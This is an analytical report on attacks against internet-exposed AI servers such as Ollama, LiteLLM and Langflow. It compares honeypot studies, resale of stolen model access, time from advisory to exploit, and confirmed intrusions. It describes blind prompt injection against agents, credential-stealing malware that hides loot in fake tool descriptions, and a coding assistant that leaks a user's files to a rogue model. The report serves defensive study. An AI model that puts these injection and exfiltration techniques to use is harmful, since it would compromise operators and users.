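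GreyNoise calls the operator a professional because both addresses had a history of trying to exploit published flaws, more than 200 in all. The newsletter post agrees that this history rules out well-meaning researchers, but it attributes the noisy scanning and general-purpose exploits to an opportunist after money. Both descriptions fit, since the operator deliberately targeted AI servers but used only publicly documented request formats and exploited no flaw in AI software.

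The other campaign GreyNoise recorded, which probed Ollama's model download, came from 62 addresses in 27 countries. Its operators waited for each server to contact an outside address, which would prove that the request had worked. The campaign peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. It also tested software that connects to Twilio, a text-messaging service, so its operators weren't interested only in AI. One technical fingerprint appeared in 99% of the attacks, which suggests a shared tool. GreyNoise thought the operators were probably researchers, but that the scale and Christmas timing suggested they were pushing the limits of acceptable testing.

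### A market for stolen access

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in the Pillar Security study *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, link one of the two scanning addresses to silver.inc, a marketplace that they say sold access to more than 30 model providers without permission. The operation first found exposed servers, then tested them with placeholder keys, listed their models and judged the quality of their answers. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal. Customers paid 40% to 60% less than the normal price, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

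Pillar's decoy recorded 35,000 sessions over about 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, though the company's average of 972 a day works out to about 36 days. GreyNoise's count does not include these sessions, but some of the same people were probably behind both sets, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

Cohen and Fogel say the operation used Shodan and Censys to find targets, because its tests came two to eight hours after public scanners had visited. They also acknowledge that the operation may have had its own scanners, which would be consistent with the same delay. The evidence that access to AI models was resold is mainly shared infrastructure and timing, and it is fairly convincing. It is also the best evidence in these studies that attackers stole something specific to AI.

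A separate campaign looking for MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic Pillar recorded by late January. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between this campaign and the marketplace, although they also describe the 35,000 sessions as coming from three "coordinated" actors. They suspect the MCP campaign was preparing to move into companies' internal networks. The searches suggest an interest in AI tools, but the campaign's next step is a guess.

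### Taking inventory

Asking a server which models it offers is called model enumeration. Zenity Labs, the security company Zenity's research team, measured it on decoy servers for Ollama, LiteLLM and two agent products from 22 February to 3 June 2026. The team counted about 60,000 greetings and version checks from 235 addresses, and about 31,000 requests for a list of models from roughly 1,000 addresses. Only 446 requests asked a model to name itself.

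Two sources again dominated, together sending about 44,000 greetings. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. The other sent about 23,000 greetings across 31 models while trying 40 different keys. Zenity Labs seems to have included these greetings in the 60,000, in which case they made up nearly three quarters of that total.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, an overview of the same decoy network, gives a much smaller total of nearly 10,000 attack attempts. That total must exclude most of the enumeration, which GreyNoise and Pillar include in what they call attack sessions. If Zenity had counted the same way, its total would have been around 100,000.

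Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most were enumeration, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for configuration files. The decoy also captured the full instructions of an AI agent built to carry out attacks.

| Study | Period | Count | Addresses | Average per address |
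|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs, greetings and version checks | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 requests | 235 | About 255 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests | 2,342 | 10 |
| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 | 104 |
| Symantec, in Help Net Security | Summer 2026 | Over 127,000 requests | Tens of thousands | Under 13 |
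| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | 11,312 | 38 |

Most visitors send far fewer requests than the average. In the Danish study, the median address sent two or three requests to a decoy, while one address sent 63,690, or 22% of the dataset. In Luxembourg, 71% of addresses sent a single request.

The studies agree better on what the requests were for. Requests for information about the server or its models made up 79% of the total in Elzer and colleagues' study and 76.5% in Lenhard's. They disagree on how many visitors tried to generate text. Only about 6% of the addresses in Lenhard's study asked a model to write anything, but 36% of those in the Danish study used Ollama's main function for generating text. The Danish decoys answered only on Ollama's usual port, where visitors are probably looking for Ollama. Vectoral's decoys also imitated vLLM and LiteLLM,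 which may draw more general scanners.

Visitors who did use the models often had ordinary purposes. On the Raspberry Pi, one visitor wanted a microprocessor's technical documentation analysed and another wanted an erotic novel. Hammouchi and Lenzini found that most requests to their Ollama decoy were for models small enough for a home computer, though they note that an Ollama server attracts tools designed for small models. Elzer and colleagues counted 501 requests to download models altered to no longer refuse harmful requests, but only 19 prompts that asked for something plainly harmful.

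Some scanners look for AI products alongside older targets. *What scanners are actually trying against AI infrastructure* (HoneyLabs, 2026) describes one address that spent 45 minutes in May 2026 looking for files where AI tools such as Claude Code and Codex keep credentials. In the same sweep, it looked for Amazon and Azure credentials, server login keys and records of typed commands. This is opportunistic discovery, although someone had clearly chosen to add AI products to the list. HoneyLabs saw about 50 to 80 addresses a week probing Ollama's port in most weeks from March to mid-May, which suggests that general scanners now check it routinely.

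### Attacks built for one product

A few visitors clearly knew the software they were attacking. Zenity's overview describes nearly 600 requests aimed at a LiteLLM feature that tests custom filtering code (CVE-2026-40217) and calls them "a practiced exploit chain, not opportunistic scanning". But the detailed account, Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code*, reports that 520 of the 569 requests were identical tests sent on 15 April, soon after the flaw became public. The hand-written exploits came from other addresses in May. The tests and exploits may have come from one operation that moved from testing to attack, or from different people who read the same advisory.

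Two of the hand-written exploits did work, though, when Zenity Labs replayed them against a vulnerable copy of LiteLLM. One returned the gateway's secrets and the other ran a command. The senders also knew LiteLLM's defaults and tried 47 keys that resembled them, which a gateway with a strong administrator key would have rejected. In another campaign, more than 20 addresses made almost 3,000 attempts to trick LiteLLM into sending its keys to a server the attackers controlled. The attempts used a bypass for an earlier request forgery fix, and the bypass stayed open through several releases. Zenity doesn't say who discovered it.

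Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and published its findings in August 2026. Intruders read LiteLLM's master key from memory, searched the places where LiteLLM keeps its settings, and asked the gateway which model it was using. An intruder on the Langflow decoy hid a miner in a folder named like the one Claude Code uses, where an administrator might overlook it. Wiz doesn't give the total number of sessions, so we can't tell how common such intruders were.

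Wiz also reports "blind" prompt injection, in which the attacker can't see the agent's reply and so tells the agent to contact an address the attacker is watching. Wiz saw this on decoys for LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, where successful intruders then installed a miner. Wiz didn't capture the injected text, so it reconstructed its printed example from the commands that ran on the decoys and from published techniques. An attacker who used a product's own features for running code might have run the same commands, so the evidence of prompt injection is weaker than the evidence of the break-ins.

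The Luxembourg decoy caught the most detailed malware in these studies. Three addresses sent its imitation of LiteLLM 601 requests, each carrying a program that collects credentials. The program first looks at processes connected with LiteLLM and checks about 80 names under which secrets are often stored, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Slack and the payment company Stripe, then tries the cloud account. It hides what it finds in the description of a made-up tool and returns that in the reply to the original request, so a company that checks only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss the theft. Wiz saw attackers use the same trick to return the output of their commands. Three days after the first version, two addresses sent a larger one that could also search Azure and Kubernetes, so someone was still developing the program.

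Sekoia, a French security company, ran a decoy Flowise server and watched one attacker steal its credentials and try to misuse its AI agent.

### Researchers and criminals look alike

Intruder sent "Hello" to Ollama servers, and Wiz tested LiteLLM's example key. Both would have looked like attacks in a decoy's logs. Zenity Labs treats both kinds of request as signs of reconnaissance.

Zenity Labs tries to separate the two groups with VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts on addresses and files. Nine of the ten busiest addresses in its enumeration study had a bad reputation on VirusTotal. But an address can get a bad reputation by scanning a lot, whoever is using it, and hosting companies reassign addresses from one customer to another.

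Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes three addresses that sent a few dozen requests using the same technique as GreyNoise's callback campaign. GreyNoise had concluded that researchers were probably behind its campaign, but Zenity Labs judged its three addresses malicious, largely because VirusTotal had flagged them. One of the three was an exit point of Tor, an anonymity network whose users share addresses, so its reputation is weak evidence about this particular visitor.

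The check can also miss attackers. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who tried to run hacking tools on the decoys' models, and VirusTotal had flagged none of their addresses.

A visitor's later behavior is better evidence of intent. Installing a cryptocurrency miner or reselling access is hard to explain as research, as are the 27 requests in the Danish study that tried to make a model ask its users for Bitcoin. Most visitors never go that far, so their intentions stay unknown. Some aren't attackers. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that someone found a decoy and offered it as a "free" model. A genuine coding assistant then connected to it and sent its session history and the contents of its user's files. The user may have thought the service was legitimate, but counting addresses would include that user among the attackers.

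### The four signs

The table applies the four signs of adversarial discovery to each study's main findings.

| Study | Chose AI on purpose | Knew the product's internals | Found or adapted a flaw before common tools | Wanted loot specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, two scanners | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| GreyNoise, callback campaign | Partly | Slightly | No | Not seen |
| Cohen and Fogel | Yes | No | No | Yes |
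| Zenity | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Symantec, in Help Net Security | Yes, for many | Slightly | No | Partly |
| Wiz | Yes | Yes | Claimed, without dates | Partly |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini, credential thief | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| Elzer and colleagues | Yes | Some visitors | No | Partly |
| Lenhard | Yes, for most | A few visitors | No | Partly |

None of the decoy records established early use of a flaw, the most telling of the four signs. Hammouchi and Lenzini write that their credential thief matched no single known CVE when they captured it. But the LiteLLM feature it abused is the one behind CVE-2026-42271, which CISA added to the KEV catalog in June 2026, in the middle of their study. Without the date of the first capture, we can't tell whether the attackers used the flaw before it was publicly recorded. One visitor to the Danish decoys, connecting from a Russian internet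 provider, named test models after a series of CVE numbers. Some of those numbers don't exist or are unrelated to Ollama, which suggests the visitor was trying out a list rather than studying the product.

The evidence that attackers knew the product's internals is stronger, but it comes from only a small part of the traffic. The credential thief accounted for 601 of 24,192 requests, about 2.5%. Those requests came from three addresses that used the same unusual client name, so a single developer may have been behind them.

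### What decoys miss

Skilled attackers are the most likely to recognise a decoy and leave. Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded no multi-step sessions by AI agents, and they think this is partly because an agent could easily find out that no model was answering. Decoys can therefore undercount the attackers most relevant to the claim about adversarial discovery.

Most decoys also imitate a careless operator's server, open to everyone or protected by a default key. An attacker specifically targeting the insurance company would have no reason to visit a decoy.

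Much of the traffic that reaches a decoy would probably reach any web server too. Kaspersky reports that the Raspberry Pi received more than 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23% concerned AI. A fair comparison would place an ordinary server at a neighbouring address and subtract its traffic from the decoy's.

Most of the companies that run decoys also sell protection, so they have an interest in calling a greeting an attack. Wiz ends its account with a list of its products, and Zenity builds detection rules from what its decoys record. Pillar takes the volume of its sessions as proof of "systematic targeting of exposed AI infrastructure rather than opportunistic scanning". Volume can't prove that, since a program can send thousands of greetings with little effort. The figures seem more reliable than the companies' interpretations, because a university and a company both found that about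 three quarters of requests were only inventory checks. Elzer and colleagues caution against treating all traffic to an open server as malicious, and they have released their records, with the visitors' addresses disguised, so others can classify the visitors themselves.

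## How fast attackers use a published flaw

Time to exploit is the time between a flaw becoming public and the first attack that uses it. It is relevant to the third sign of adversarial discovery, the use of a flaw before common tools check for it. The decoy records described so far mostly lacked the dates needed to establish that sign, but a few decoy operators recorded them, sometimes to the minute.

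### Three clocks

The measured time between a flaw's publication and the first attack that uses it depends on which event counts as publication. That could be the code fix, which anyone can read as soon as an open-source project uploads it; the advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions; or the CVE entry, which many companies' alerting tools rely on. These events can happen days or months apart, and not always in that order.

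For a flaw in the inference engine LMDeploy, the measured time from publication to attack depends heavily on which notice is counted as publication. LMDeploy's developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory published an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-33626, on their project page on 18 April 2026. The US National Vulnerability Database created its entry on 20 April, and GitHub, which hosts the project, added the advisory to its searchable global database on 21 April. An attacker first tried the flaw on a decoy early on 22 April, 84 hours after the first notice, 30 hours after the CVE entry and 12.5 hours after the global advisory.

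The last figure comes from *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) by Sysdig, the cloud security company that ran the decoy. Sysdig counts from the global advisory because, it argues, nobody can easily search the notices on individual project pages. That is fair for a defender who depends on automatic alerts, but it is a more doubtful measure of attackers' speed, because an attacker who targets AI software could watch the pages of a few dozen projects. Clark's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) also counts from the global advisory, for a flaw in LiteLLM's database queries. The first attack came 36 hours after that advisory but 127 hours after LiteLLM's own.

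The time between a code fix and the first attack is the hardest to measure, because developers often upload a fix without announcing it. Wiz says attackers use the period before the announcement but gives no dates. One possible example is Langflow, which fixed a missing ownership check, CVE-2026-55255, in April 2026. VulnCheck, which collects evidence of exploitation, listed the flaw as exploited on 26 June. By then, attackers could have had two or three months to study the fix, though nobody knows whether any did.

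A flaw can also become public before it is fixed. CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in the LiteLLM feature that tests custom filters, became public on 10 April, five days before the corrected version came out. Zenity Labs recorded the first probes on the day of the fix, so the time to exploit was five days counted from publication and zero counted from the fix. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* also reports attacks on LiteLLM flaws "sometimes within a day of publication". It names only two flaws, this one and one from 2024 that is older than the decoys, and neither fits the claim unless the time is counted from the fix.

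### What an advisory gives away

An advisory has to list the unsafe versions and the feature to switch off until operators can update, but attackers can use the same information to find the flaw. LMDeploy's advisory identified the affected file and the input that the engine failed to check, and it included a sample of the faulty code. If the software is open source, an attacker can then install the old version on a private machine and test attacks until one works, without alerting anyone.

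Even if an advisory is vague, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the code before and after the patch, as researchers do. For instance, anyone who reads LiteLLM's fix for its database flaw can see that the old code mixed the caller's key into the query.

Reports that attackers struck with "no public exploit" need careful reading. Sysdig uses the phrase about Marimo, a notebook program for writing and running Python, but according to Endor Labs, a software security company, Marimo's advisory contained a complete demonstration of the attack. The phrase means that nobody had posted a separate attack program, and readers can learn little from it about how much work attackers had left to do.

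Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) has better evidence of work by an attacker. GitHub published the advisory for Langflow's public-workflow flaw at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the first attempt reached Sysdig's decoys at 16:04 the next day. The first four addresses sent identical requests from Nuclei, an open-source scanner that reads its checks from small files called templates. Nuclei's public collection had no template for this flaw yet, so someone had written one privately within a day, which is the third sign of adversarial discovery.

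Those first requests only tested whether the flaw worked, as a researcher might. The theft started about 25 hours after the advisory, when an attacker used custom scripts to copy environment variables from the server and search it for files containing secrets. Sysdig counted six addresses in 48 hours but suspects they belonged to far fewer people, because the scanning addresses shared a template and the other two sent stolen data to the same server.

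### Fast cases and slow ones

The table measures each gap from the advisory's publication. Where a project also had an earlier notice, the gap starts at the publication time in GitHub's global database. Times are in UTC.

| Flaw | Made public | First attack seen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | May 2026 | May 2026 | Under 4 hours |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 21 April 2026, 15:04 | 22 April, 03:35 | 12.5 hours |
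| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | 20 hours |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 24 April 2026, 16:17 | 26 April, 04:24 | 36 hours |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-40217 | 10 April 2026 | 15 April | 5 days |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | By 23 January 2026 | At most 53 days |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0768 | 9 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 232 days |

The fastest case is PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of AI agents. It shipped with an old server component that had its login switched off, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* (2026). A missing login takes little ingenuity to exploit, which may be why attackers targeted it so soon after the flaw was disclosed.

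"First attack seen" covers very different events. For CVE-2026-40217 it means harmless probes, and the hand-written exploits followed only in May.

The LiteLLM database attacker behaved more like someone who had studied the product. Clark reports that the attacker went directly to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and environment settings, and ignored the user and team tables. When a request with a lower-case table name returned nothing, the attacker retried with LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's database design or had help from a language model. The knowledge may instead have belonged to the author of an automated tool, because the last request was a crude catch-all that looked to Clark like such a tool reaching the end of its list. Nobody used a stolen key afterwards, and Clark does not call the incident a confirmed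 compromise.

Sysdig similarly takes the LMDeploy attacker's actions as a sign that the attacker understood the engine's design. In eight minutes, the attacker used the engine to probe for cloud credentials and internal databases, then tried an administrative function that cuts the link between two parts of a distributed engine. But the attacker had just downloaded the server's list of functions, and Sysdig thinks the function's name almost certainly came from there, so choosing it would have taken much less study than learning the design.

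Attackers seem to have been slow to use CVE-2026-0768, even though it lets an outsider run code on Langflow without logging in. GCVE (2026) dates its publication to 9 January and the first known exploitation to 29 August. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had seen more than 360 attempts, mostly from Russia, by the following Monday. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (2026) quotes VulnCheck as knowing of no public exploit even then. Nobody has explained the delay. Attackers may not have needed this flaw, because it affects only versions up to 1.4.2 and they already had another that worked on many old Langflow servers.

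The delay for CVE-2025-34291 is easier to understand, because an attacker has to lure a logged-in Langflow user to a malicious web page and can't just scan the internet for open servers.

### Langflow's run of exploited flaws

CVE-2025-34291 also shows how a catalogue can make attackers look slow. The security company Obsidian Security described the flaw in December 2025, and CISA added it to its KEV catalog in May 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). VulnCheck had listed it on 23 January in its own, much longer catalogue of exploited flaws. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) gives both sets of dates for Langflow.

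| Langflow flaw | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-21445 | 9 April 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 8 June 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-0769 | 24 June 2026 | Not listed |
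| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2024-37014 | 1 August 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55450 | 9 August 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 11 August 2026 | Not listed |

"Not listed" was the status when Reiter and colleagues wrote in August. At the end of that month, CVE-2026-0768 brought the total to thirteen flaws, twelve of them first seen in use during 2026.

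When both organisations listed a flaw, CISA listed it between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck. CISA also listed other AI flaws some time after the first attacks. It added LiteLLM's database flaw on 8 May, according to The Hacker News (2026), 12 days after the first attempt Clark recorded.

VulnCheck's dates also lag behind attacks. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable copies of the software as decoys, which it calls canaries. An intruder using CVE-2026-5027 had an interactive session on one by 20 May. VulnCheck listed the flaw on 8 June, the day its staff investigated the machine.

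Reiter and colleagues are probably right that the run of listings shows increasing interest in Langflow, but VulnCheck also put its Langflow decoys online during 2026, which would lead it to notice more attacks. Attackers could also use old flaws. In April 2026, one intruder got into a decoy through CVE-2025-3248, a year after Langflow had fixed it. Two months later, the same intruder used CVE-2026-0769 on that machine and then began scanning for other targets.

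### The figures for software in general

*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 884 flaws of all kinds for which VulnCheck first found evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a lower share for the first half of 2026, 23.43% of 495 flaws, although the median time from CVE entry to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

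The percentages below show why a lower share of immediate attacks is compatible with a shorter median. They are calculated from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| From CVE entry to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 36.2% | 29.9% |

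Attackers used about 38% of the flaws within a month in 2025 and about 39% in early 2026. The median fell from 120 days to 80 mainly because fewer of the newly listed flaws were more than a year old, so the drop doesn't mean that companies have 40 fewer days to patch.

The same-day figure also does not mean that attackers knew of 29% of the flaws before anyone else. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some had appeared in public advisories before they had CVE entries. For example, Sysdig (2026) saw the first attack on Marimo's flaw, CVE-2026-39987, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory of 8 April. The CVE entry came at 17:16 UTC on 9 April, at least seven hours after the attack (OSV, *CVE-2026-39987*, 2026). VulnCheck counts this as exploitation before publication, although the advisory was already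 public.

### The flaws that drop out

All these percentages cover only flaws known to have been exploited, and most flaws never are. According to VulnCheck (2026), attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws with 2025 CVE numbers by the end of that year. The security company Expel found "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of more than 1,250 AI-related entries, but its definition includes published demonstrations and predictive scores as well as attacks. The share that attackers actually used must therefore be lower, and the 4.2% can't be compared directly with VulnCheck's 1%.

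Measuring the gap with decoys introduces its own biases. Sysdig put its Langflow and LMDeploy decoys online after the advisories appeared, so it could not have seen any earlier attacks. Even after that, the first attack on a real server may come before the first visit to a decoy, so the true gap for a given flaw may be shorter than the reported one. Across flaws as a whole, however, the published gaps are biased towards short ones, because a security company whose decoy attracts no attacks for three weeks is unlikely to publish a post about it.

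Exploitation in recent years also looks faster than it is, because slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. Sysdig cites a project called Zero Day Clock, which puts the median time to exploit at 771 days for 2018 and a few hours for 2024. The project probably groups flaws by the year they became public. If so, attackers have had many years to exploit the 2018 flaws but only about two to exploit the 2024 flaws. CVE-2026-0768, for example, would have been missing from any such calculation in July 2026, but by September it would have been included with a time to exploit of 232 days.

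### A weekly patch and a 20-hour window

Suppose the insurance company has its Langflow server on the open internet and installs updates every Tuesday at noon UTC. The advisory for CVE-2026-33017 came out on a Tuesday, eight hours after that week's updates. Even if a corrected version was ready immediately, the company wouldn't install it until 24 March, 160 hours after the advisory. Attackers started using the flaw 20 hours after the advisory, so the server would be open to them for 140 hours.

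The company was unlucky with its timing, but the average case is not much better. If advisories arrive at random times, the chance that the next weekly update falls within the first 20 hours is 20/168, or 12%. The server is exposed after hour 20 for an average of 148² / (2 × 168), or about 65 hours. With daily updates, the chance rises to 20/24, or 83%, and the average exposure after hour 20 falls to about 20 minutes.

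This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes attackers reach every server by hour 20. They had reached only the first of Sysdig's decoys by then, and they might take days to reach a particular company or never find it. The calculation also assumes a patch exists. Without one, the only protection is to close off the public-workflow feature.

Official patching deadlines are also longer than the window. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days, which would still leave up to 52 hours of exposure. Waiting for CISA to add this flaw to its KEV catalog would have been worse, since that happened a week after the first attack.

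### Whether attackers are faster with AI software

A fair comparison of AI platforms with other software needs the same observer using the same method at about the same time. Sysdig's series from spring 2026 comes closest. It includes Marimo, which is not an AI platform in the sense used here, though data scientists are among its likely users. Attackers used the published Marimo flaw in under ten hours. They took under four hours for PraisonAI, twelve and a half for LMDeploy, and longer for Langflow and LiteLLM. These times show no sign of a difference between AI platforms and other software, and five flaws, all chosen because somebody attacked them, couldn't establish one.

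VulnCheck's larger sample gives a similar result. AI products accounted for 28 of the 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Of the ten categories compared, Garrity names security tools, developer tools, device management and desktop applications as those that attackers exploited faster than others. AI was also compared but is not on that list.

CISA's listing dates don't show that attackers exploit flaws in AI software faster than other flaws. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA had fallen from 8.5 days to 5.0, but Langflow's public-workflow flaw took eight days and LiteLLM's database flaw took fourteen. The delays probably reflect how long CISA takes to gather evidence about young open-source projects, and attackers had been using both flaws for at least a week before CISA listed them.

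Attackers seem to use AI flaws about as fast as they use flaws in comparable software. Sysdig, which has an interest in alarming its customers, also calls the AI nature of LMDeploy "incidental" to the speed of the attack. Obscurity did not protect LMDeploy, which was attacked sooner than Langflow despite having fewer than 8,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) compared with Langflow's 145,000.

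A practitioner interviewed by SC Media about LiteLLM argued that the speed was not new and that attackers had become more precise. The requests to LiteLLM's database support this argument better than the timings do. Even the most precise of these attackers started from a flaw the developers had already publicly described. None of the dated cases shows an attacker finding an unknown flaw in an AI platform.

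## Attacks on companies' own AI servers

A decoy has no customers and no working keys, so it can't show what an intruder does with them. The few confirmed intrusions into organisations' own AI software can show this, but they aren't a random sample. Microsoft could reconstruct its three cases because its security software recorded what happened on the machines. Lumen, a US telecommunications company, found a campaign against thousands of servers because it could see infected machines contacting the same control servers. NEAR AI, which sells access to models, described a breach of its own systems. An intruder who copies a gateway's keys in one visit and leaves is much less likely to appear in a published account than one who installs a cryptocurrency miner, which loads the processor heavily and stays connected to a mining service. Security companies also have more reason to write about a break-in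 at an AI gateway than one at a PDF converter.

### A gateway robbed of its keys and used for mining

Microsoft is highly confident that the intruder in its LiteLLM case came in through the gateway's internet-facing interface, because the gateway's process started the first malicious commands. It is less certain which flaws the intruder used, but the evidence fits the pair that Horizon3.ai combined in June, one in LiteLLM's preview of MCP servers and the other in Starlette.

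The intruder who stole keys from the gateway's environment and database, as described earlier, took steps to get past obstacles. They sent out the environment variables with a program that tried three download tools in turn, in case one was missing or blocked, and sent out the database records in small encoded pieces. The intruder also fetched a second program, disguised as a system service, which searched for other people's miners and deleted their scheduled tasks to make room for its own.

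Finally, to keep access, the intruder added a login key to one of the machine's service accounts and set files so that ordinary deletion would fail. Updating LiteLLM would have closed the original hole but left this access in place. Microsoft doesn't name the victim or report anyone using the stolen keys, so the confirmed loss is the keys and some processor time. The intrusion was visible in Microsoft's records because the gateway started command shells and download tools, which a program that forwards requests to models has little reason to do.

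This intruder, or whoever wrote the tools, knew which LiteLLM tables to copy. Microsoft also links one scanning address to attacks on several AI products, which suggests that someone chose targets because they ran AI. The mining suggests otherwise, since it would have worked on any server.

The RAGFlow intruder went to more trouble to steal something specific to AI systems, the keys for model providers. The intruder first made the server fetch an outside address, which confirmed that it could be made to do so, and returned several days later to run code. Microsoft can't tell which flaw made that possible. The code that intercepted newly entered provider keys reloaded at every restart. If an administrator had suspected a leak and replaced the keys before anyone cleaned the server, the intruder would have captured the new keys too.

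A login flaw in Kestra let an outsider submit a workflow that ran commands. The intruder installed a miner and later stored collected data in Kestra's own database, which left fewer files for defenders to find. Many companies run Kestra without any AI, so Microsoft's description of all three as "AI workloads" makes them look slightly more alike than they are.

In a similar case, an intruder apparently used a company's server to mine cryptocurrency and ignored the AI models the server could access. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a rented Amazon server, named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had permission to use expensive models on Bedrock. On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace noticed traffic from the server that looked like cryptocurrency mining and alerted the owner, and the server was soon offline.

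### PoeLLM and servers without the fix

Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, discovered the PoeLLM malware while investigating attacks on other systems. In early June 2026, the team saw a hacked Ivanti Sentry, a gateway appliance for company networks, contact an unfamiliar server and then start scanning for other victims. According to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026), the campaign had been running since April and had infected more than 3,400 servers, mostly in the US and Western Europe.

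The malware is named for how it finds its control server. It reads a poem on GitHub in which four words, in fixed positions, stand for the four numbers of the server's internet address. The operator can move all the infected machines to a new server by changing those words, and did so 11 times.

In May the operator began scanning the internet, mostly for ports 3000 and 4000. Ports are numbered entry points on a server. The PDF converter Gotenberg usually uses 3000, and LiteLLM usually uses 4000. When the scan found a vulnerable server, another machine sent it a request that made it download the malware. For LiteLLM, the request used the same preview flaw as in Microsoft's case. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) reports that the operator combined this flaw with the Starlette flaw and so needed no key. Infected servers mined cryptocurrency and looked for more victims, and some later tried to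 guess passwords on other machines. The malware also gave the operator remote control, so the owners may have lost more than computing time.

Many of these infections were avoidable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, LiteLLM had released a fix for its flaw in April, before the wide scanning started. Yet the campaign was still infecting new servers when Lumen published its findings in October. The insurance company's Tuesday updates were too slow for the fastest attacks on Langflow but would probably have been quick enough here. Ankura gives a peak of about 800 active servers a day, less than a quarter of the total infected, so the operator seems to have regularly lost machines and needed new ones.

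Most of the victims appeared to be running outdated versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama, according to Black Lotus Labs. The team thinks attackers want these servers because they can hold useful information and are often open to the internet with known flaws. Being exposed with known flaws isn't specific to AI software, and it applies equally to the hundreds of victims running Gotenberg or Gitea, a tool for hosting source code. Gitea and Gotenberg both normally use port 3000, so a scan for Gotenberg could have found Gitea by accident. Ollama uses neither that port nor LiteLLM's, and Tom's Hardware notes that Lumen didn't explain how the malware got into Ollama servers. Some of them may have had LiteLLM on the same machine.

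PoeLLM's operator clearly chose to attack LiteLLM, but the evidence for an interest in AI itself is weak. The main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service, and a PDF converter's hardware can mine as well as a gateway's. In TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'*, the researchers say that an operator who relied on only one or two flaws might soon have run out of victims. This suggests that AI software is a good source of badly maintained servers.

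By contrast, QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* found that NadMesh, the botnet that searched Shodan for AI products, scanned other targets too but gave the addresses of AI services the highest priority.

A backdoor that appeared later in the year combines mining with close study of an AI product. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis that the AI model Claude carried out for the blog's owner, describes Linux malware that also finds its server through a four-line poem. Its operator may be the same as PoeLLM's, or may have copied the trick. Since mid-November, new builds have been able to pose as an online store of models. When an exposed Ollama server downloads the fake model, the model's file names lead outside Ollama's model folder and put a mining program on the machine. The attacker learned how Ollama stores its files to steal computing power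 that almost any server could provide.

### Cloud credentials through MLflow

By 20 August 2026, attackers were using a webhook flaw in MLflow, CVE-2026-64849, to steal credentials and secrets, SecurityWeek reported. They didn't need to install anything on the server because MLflow made the requests for them, so the server would have held little evidence of the theft. Its owner would be more likely to notice the theft in the cloud provider's activity log, which would show the server's credentials being used from an unfamiliar address.

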